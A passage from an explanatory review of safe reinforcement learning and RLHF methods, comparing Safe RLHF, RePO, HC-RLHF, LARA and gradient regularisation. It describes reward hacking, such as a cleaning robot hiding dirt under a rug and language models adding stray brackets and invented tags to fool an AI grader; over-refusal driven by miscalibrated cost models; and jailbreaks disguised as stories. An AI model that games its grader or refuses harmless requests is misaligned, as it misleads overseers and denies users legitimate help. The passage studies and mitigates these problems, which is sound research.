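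Training against regret could have a similar effect. Suppose one training room in 100 has a rug. In that room, cleaning properly returns 5.9 and hiding the dirt returns 9.0, so cleaning properly has a regret of 3.1 on the sensor's reward. Averaged over all the rooms, this is only 0.03, and ordinary training may never teach the robot to use the rug. An adversary seeking high regret would keep choosing rooms with rugs until the robot learned to use them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but note that it may not be in practice. When an agent fails in unusual situations, designers should therefore find out whether the reward or the learned goal is wrong before training it on more of them.

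### Caution against adaptation

Keeping a policy close to a reference policy limits reward hacking. However, the guarantee in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* covers only behavior that the reference policy sometimes shows, and a new environment may require different behavior.

Suppose the robot's reference policy comes from a dry building, where it drove slowly past the shelf in one job out of 100. On the wet floor, driving slowly is worth 1.8 more than driving fast. If we treat the speed as a single choice and apply a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of driving slowly by exp(1.8). The robot then drives slowly in only 6 per cent of jobs and keeps skidding. If the reference policy never drove slowly, the robot never will, however weak the penalty.

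The same penalty may restrain a harmful action less than a useful one. If the reference policy also hid dirt in one job in 100, and hiding it earns 3.7 more proxy reward than careful cleaning on the wet floor, the robot would hide it about 29 per cent of the time. The penalty's effect depends on how rare an action was and how much proxy reward it earns, but not on why it was rare.

The theorem establishes where the guarantee ends, and the arithmetic follows from the penalty. Designers would plausibly face this conflict when a real environment changes, but that is an inference. They could record a new reference policy by having people drive the robot carefully on the wet floor, but the robot would have to wait for it. Shah and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which the system keeps every goal that fits its training and asks people when those goals disagree. They warn that this may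 be too conservative if it requires unanimous agreement.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, from April 2026, lowers an action's score when the evidence for its value is unreliable. The method trains five separate estimates of the action's value and collects several people's ratings of its reward. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

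score = μ ÷ (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m measures disagreement among the five estimates, and σ_h measures disagreement among the people. The other symbols are weights, and β here is one of them. In the experiments λ was 2, and α and β were 0.5. An action with an estimated value of 10 keeps a score of 10 if everyone agrees, but scores only 3.3 if σ_m and σ_h are both 1.

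The main tests used gridworlds with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave 4 points but were harmful under the true reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average during the last 100 episodes, while an agent using the new method visited them 274 times, or 93.6 per cent less often. An agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization visited them 4,301 times, presumably because its cost function did not count traps. On a smaller grid, the agent visited traps 4 times per episode when it used only the disagreement among estimates, 9 times when it used only the disagreement among people, and almost never when it used both.

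The experiments also included two simulated walking robots. On one, standard agents reached returns of about 350, which the paper attributes to exploiting flaws in the simulator. The new method stayed near 110, the level of a separately trained policy that walked steadily.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The human raters were simulated, and the experiment made the third rater's errors five times as large at the traps as elsewhere, so the raters' disagreement marked the places to avoid. On the smallest grid, the new agent's true return was −4.0, which is the penalty for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal, so it seems to have avoided the traps without accomplishing the task. The reported numbers also conflict, because a second table for the ten-by-ten grid gives 141 trap visits for the standard agent and 10 for the new one, over what are described as the same 100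 episodes.

The formula also fails when μ is negative. Dividing by a larger number then brings the score closer to zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. An action with an estimated value of −10 and both disagreements at 1 scores −3.3, which beats an action with an estimated value of −5 and no disagreement. The paper's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values of μ.

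Disagreement is also an imperfect sign that a reward is wrong. If all five estimates come from the same dirt sensor and the people judge rooms by their appearance, both the estimates and the people may rate a room with dirt under the rug as clean. In an unfamiliar building, the estimates may disagree about useful actions as much as about harmful ones, so the method discounts both.

The method assumes that any safety constraints are correctly specified, and the paper suggests combining it with constrained RL. But a new environment can make a cost function wrong in the same way as a reward. If the robot's cost function counts only broken vases and the new building has glass lamps, discounting the cleaning reward does not add a penalty for breaking lamps.

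## Where do the three aims collide in training language models?

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. A reward model or an automatic grader supplies the proxy reward, and a second learned model supplies the cost. Distribution shift comes from users, whose prompts differ from those in training, sometimes because the user is trying to get a harmful answer.

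Conflicts between the aims are easier to see in language model training than in most robot tasks. A refusal is usually the safest answer but also the least useful, and the most complete answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous.

### How Safe RLHF works

Ordinary RLHF trains one reward model on people's overall preferences. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, the people comparing two answers have to weigh a thorough reply against a refusal, and they may not agree. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements and turned harmlessness into a constraint. Their method has five steps:

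1. The language model writes three to six answers to each prompt. Crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. For each pair of answers, they then say which is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is less harmful.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. It gives each answer a score R, such that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).
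3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons in the same way. It also learns from the safety labels, which push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward, while a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight on the average cost.
5. From the second round on, researchers search for prompts that still produce harmful answers, add them to the training set and repeat the cycle.

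After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts had fallen to 2.45 per cent, from 53.08 per cent for the original Alpaca-7B model. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original. Its harmlessness rating rose by 238 points, which corresponds to winning about 80 per cent. The evaluation included a tenth of the prompts from each search for weaknesses, so it partly tested the model on familiar kinds of attack.

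Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they labelled helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 per cent). Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

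*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapted this approach by combining the harm limit with a method that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### What an average limit permits

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they couldn't guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. Peng, Guo and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

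A limit on average cost is weaker in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, where the cost of an episode can't fall below zero. The Safe RLHF cost model gives harmless answers negative scores, which offset the positive scores of harmful ones. A model can therefore meet the limit by making its safe answers more guarded, which reduces helpfulness without removing any harm.

Peng and colleagues showed this with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, but their own method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe answers. RePO counts only the positive part of each cost, so the −10 counts as zero and the two answers above have an average penalty of 2.5. The update uses only reward for safe answers and weighs reward against cost for unsafe ones.

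This is provably equivalent to limiting the cost of every answer, provided that the multiplier can grow without bound. But a language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so training can make unsafe answers rarer but can hardly rule them out.

A multiplier that keeps changing also makes training less stable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, therefore use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit d:

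maximise J_r(π) − λ × max(0, J_c(π) − d)

According to their theorem, if λ is at least R_max ÷ ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most ε. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 10 and the designers tolerate an excess of 0.1, λ has to be at least 100. The theorem as stated also allows negative rewards, but λ then has to be twice as large, because breaking the limit can gain up to 2R_max in reward.

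Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the theorem may not cover the models they trained. Their penalty still applies to the average cost, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones, but only to a limited extent because the cost scores run from 0 to 1.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole range of a policy's costs with that of a reference policy. Its method, RAD, ranks each policy's costs from lowest to highest, compares the two lists at every rank, and requires the total improvement to reach a set level. The paper reports fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, both on test prompts like those in training and on the less familiar HarmBench prompts, with competitive helpfulness.

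RAD's formula doesn't fully prevent low costs on some answers from compensating for high costs on others, because it adds up the improvements and leaves out the ranks where costs got worse. Suppose the reference policy's two answers have costs of 0 and 2, and the new policy's have costs of −6 and 5. The lower cost falls by 6 and the higher cost rises by 3, but the formula counts the rise as zero, so the average improvement is 3. The new policy therefore passes any requirement up to 3, although its worst answer is more harmful than the reference policy's. Designers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the highest costs.

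### Certifying the final model

A model that meets its limit on the training prompts may do so by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final examination. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the rest, under a deliberately strict version of the limit. It then measures the costs of the model's answers to the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average:

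upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation ÷ √m

where m is the number of answers and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5, the limit is 0 and the designers accept a 10 per cent risk of error. With 4,000 answers, the upper bound on the average cost is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 400 answers, the bound is about 0.12, so the method rejects the same model for lack of evidence.

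The method guarantees at most a 10 per cent chance, or whatever risk the designers choose, of returning a model that breaks the limit. This guarantee assumes that the average of the sampled costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Because the method uses the cost model to define harm, it can't detect harms that the cost model misses.

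In 30 trials at the 10 per cent level, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also trained one model with Safe RLHF and one with HC-RLHF at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

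GPT-4 judged the stricter method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 test prompts and less helpful on 30. It judged them more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. A tighter limit therefore doesn't always make a model less useful, though later tests suggest that a language model may be a poor judge of this trade-off.

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that its standard updates may satisfy the limit only on average over training, as with the office robot that kept switching between its two routes. Developers release the last model, which may exceed the limit. An examination can reveal this but not correct it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce the swings during training by anticipating the next change. If the model exceeded its limit by 4 in the previous round and by 3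 in this one, their method updates the multiplier as if the excess were already 2.

An example with two possible answers illustrates the problem. One is useful but may appear at most 30 per cent of the time, and the other earns no reward. At the correct multiplier of 1, both answers are worth the same. Standard updates kept missing this solution, while the anticipating updates settled on it.

Li and colleagues prove that, under exact updates, the distance to the best policy and multiplier stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires bounded rewards, some policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin, and a reference policy that gives every answer at least some minimum probability. For neural networks, training reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and on that minimum probability. That probability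 can be extremely small for long answers, so the theorem may be uninformative about real models.

They also trained Alpaca-7B with deliberately large update steps. The standard method became less safe by the end of training, while the new method met the limit and earned more reward. They scored the results with the same reward and cost models used in training, so the experiment tested stability but didn't show whether the answers were safe.

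All these methods treat each conversation as a single prompt and answer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to continuing interactions and does not fit reward models. Its two algorithms provably converge to the best policy.

Such methods may learn by trying slightly altered versions of the model and collecting people's reactions. An altered version can break the limit even if the main one doesn't. To prevent this, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends safe exploration to language models by requiring every version that interacts with people during training to satisfy all the limits, which it guarantees with high probability.

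### Setting the penalty at the time of use

Retraining a model whenever its safety requirements change is expensive. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that leaves the model unchanged. LARA samples several answers from the model and picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward score, c is the cost score and λ is the weight on the cost score.

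LARA chooses λ using a small set of calibration prompts. In theory, the expected cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this was 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the limit, while larger ones met it but made the answers less helpful, and raising λ to 2.0 made them only marginally less harmful.

LARA's estimate of λ provably approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and sampled answers grow, but the bound is too loose for practical use. If reward and cost scores lie between −1 and 1, the KL penalty has a weight of 1 and the search covers values of λ from 0 to 2, the theorem applies only with more than 6 billion sampled answers per prompt. The evidence that LARA works with small samples is therefore experimental.

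On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-N sampling gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the model. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, did better than all of them. LARA also works with samplers that choose one token at a time, but the limit is then only approximate.

The comparison also raises doubts about language models as judges. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, changing λ made little difference. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, while those from two separate scoring models correlated at only 0.13. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the GPT judge tends to merge the two qualities. If GPT-4 did the same in the HC-RLHF tests, those results can't show how much a stricter limit reduces helpfulness.

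### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. It can result from a high penalty on harm or from a cost model that misclassifies harmless answers as harmful.

In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the model replies that this requires a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own classifier scored it 0.05. Suppose the answer earns 1 point more reward than a refusal, and a refusal has a cost of 0. The language model would then refuse once λ, the weight on cost, exceeded 1.25 under the first score, but only once it exceeded 20 under the second.

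Pandit and colleagues blame two features of the cost model. It reacts to words such as "dangerous" or "unethical" regardless of context. It also learns from comparisons, so it has to rate one answer as more harmful even when both are safe. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They train their classifier on the labels alone.

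The original cost model passed only 94 of Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts, and human experts confirmed 86 of those as safe. The new classifier passed 786 of the same answers, of which the experts confirmed 714. The original model had therefore rejected at least 628 safe answers. The new classifier accepts far more safe answers, but about 9 per cent of the answers that each model passed were unsafe, which still leaves room for safety hacking.

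These errors don't necessarily make a model refuse more often. XSTest, an independent benchmark, mixes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words with 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers found that the Safe RLHF model responded properly to 221 of the harmless prompts, compared with 225 for the model that Pandit and colleagues trained. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 18 of those 221 responses acceptable. The Safe RLHF model may not have learned to refuse more often because the cost model also penalises refusals. It gave a score of 0.70 to a reply that called a request "dangerous and unethical", so refusing would not have reduced the cost by much.

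### Safety on unfamiliar prompts

A model can break a limit on its average cost when the mix of prompts changes, even if it responds to each prompt as before. Suppose a model has an average cost of −2 on ordinary prompts and 8 on provocative ones. If a tenth of the test prompts are provocative, its overall average is −1, which stays within a limit of zero. If 30 per cent of users' prompts are provocative, the average rises to 1 and the model breaks the limit.

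Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the HC-RLHF guarantee assumes such changes don't occur. LARA's λ also depends on the calibration prompts. Its designers suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of those prompts and choosing one of the higher values. This accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for kinds of attack that are absent from the prompts.

Pandit and colleagues tested their model and Safe RLHF on 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as something innocent, such as a scene in a story. Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 98 of them and their own model to 14. However, they graded the answers with their own cost model, which they had also used to train their language model. Human judges found a smaller advantage in a broader comparison on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, preferring Pandit and colleagues' model on harmlessness 59 per cent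 of the time and on helpfulness 54 per cent.

Their model beat SACPO, a stronger competitor, in 60 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness but only 52 per cent on harmlessness. They warn that their models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve. Developers can add new attacks to the training data, as in Safe RLHF's second and third rounds, but this protects only against known attacks.

### Exploiting the grader

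Developers often use a KL penalty to limit reward hacking, but it can also restrict useful learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method lets the model move further from its starting point but discourages it from settling where the proxy reward is very sensitive to small changes.

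They argue that the true quality of an answer should change gradually between similar answers. If the proxy reward rises steeply when the model adds a few odd symbols, for example, the proxy is probably wrong. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore maximises

proxy return − γ × (length of its gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the proxy return changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and calculates it again. In one experiment, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds the model took to write the answers.

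Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. One grader used a fixed rule to compare the final answer with the correct one. The other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which received the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Grader and size of the trained model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
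|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Whether the KL penalty helped depended on the grader. Under the fixed rule, it lowered the smaller model's performance by nearly 8 percentage points. Under the language-model grader, the larger model lost almost all its ability without a penalty, even as the grader gave it higher scores. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add excessive brackets and invented formatting tags, which misled this grader. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases.

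It also helped with learned reward models. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions won 59.2 per cent of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8 per cent with a KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. In a separate task of summarising online posts, the gradient and the reward model's errors tended to shrink together.

Some of the benefits of gradient regularisation have little to do with reward hacking. On harder mathematics problems graded by a fixed rule, a model trained without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions while getting slightly worse on the hard ones. Ackermann and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the grader made no mistakes, so the model had only become worse at part of its task. With gradient regularisation, the overall score rose from 54.8 to 57.6 per cent.

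The theory assumes that answers vary continuously and that the distance between them can be measured, which is difficult for text. It also covers only steep errors. If a grader consistently accepts any confident answer, the proxy reward may be high and flat over a wide range of wrong answers, and gradient regularisation could then steer training towards them. Ackermann and colleagues didn't observe this, but they warn that a small gradient could then be falsely reassuring.

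The tested models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often the largest current models exploit their graders or how well the method would restrain them. The experiments also included no harm limit. Developers who combine the two methods would have to check whether the penalty steers the model towards flat errors in the cost model as well.
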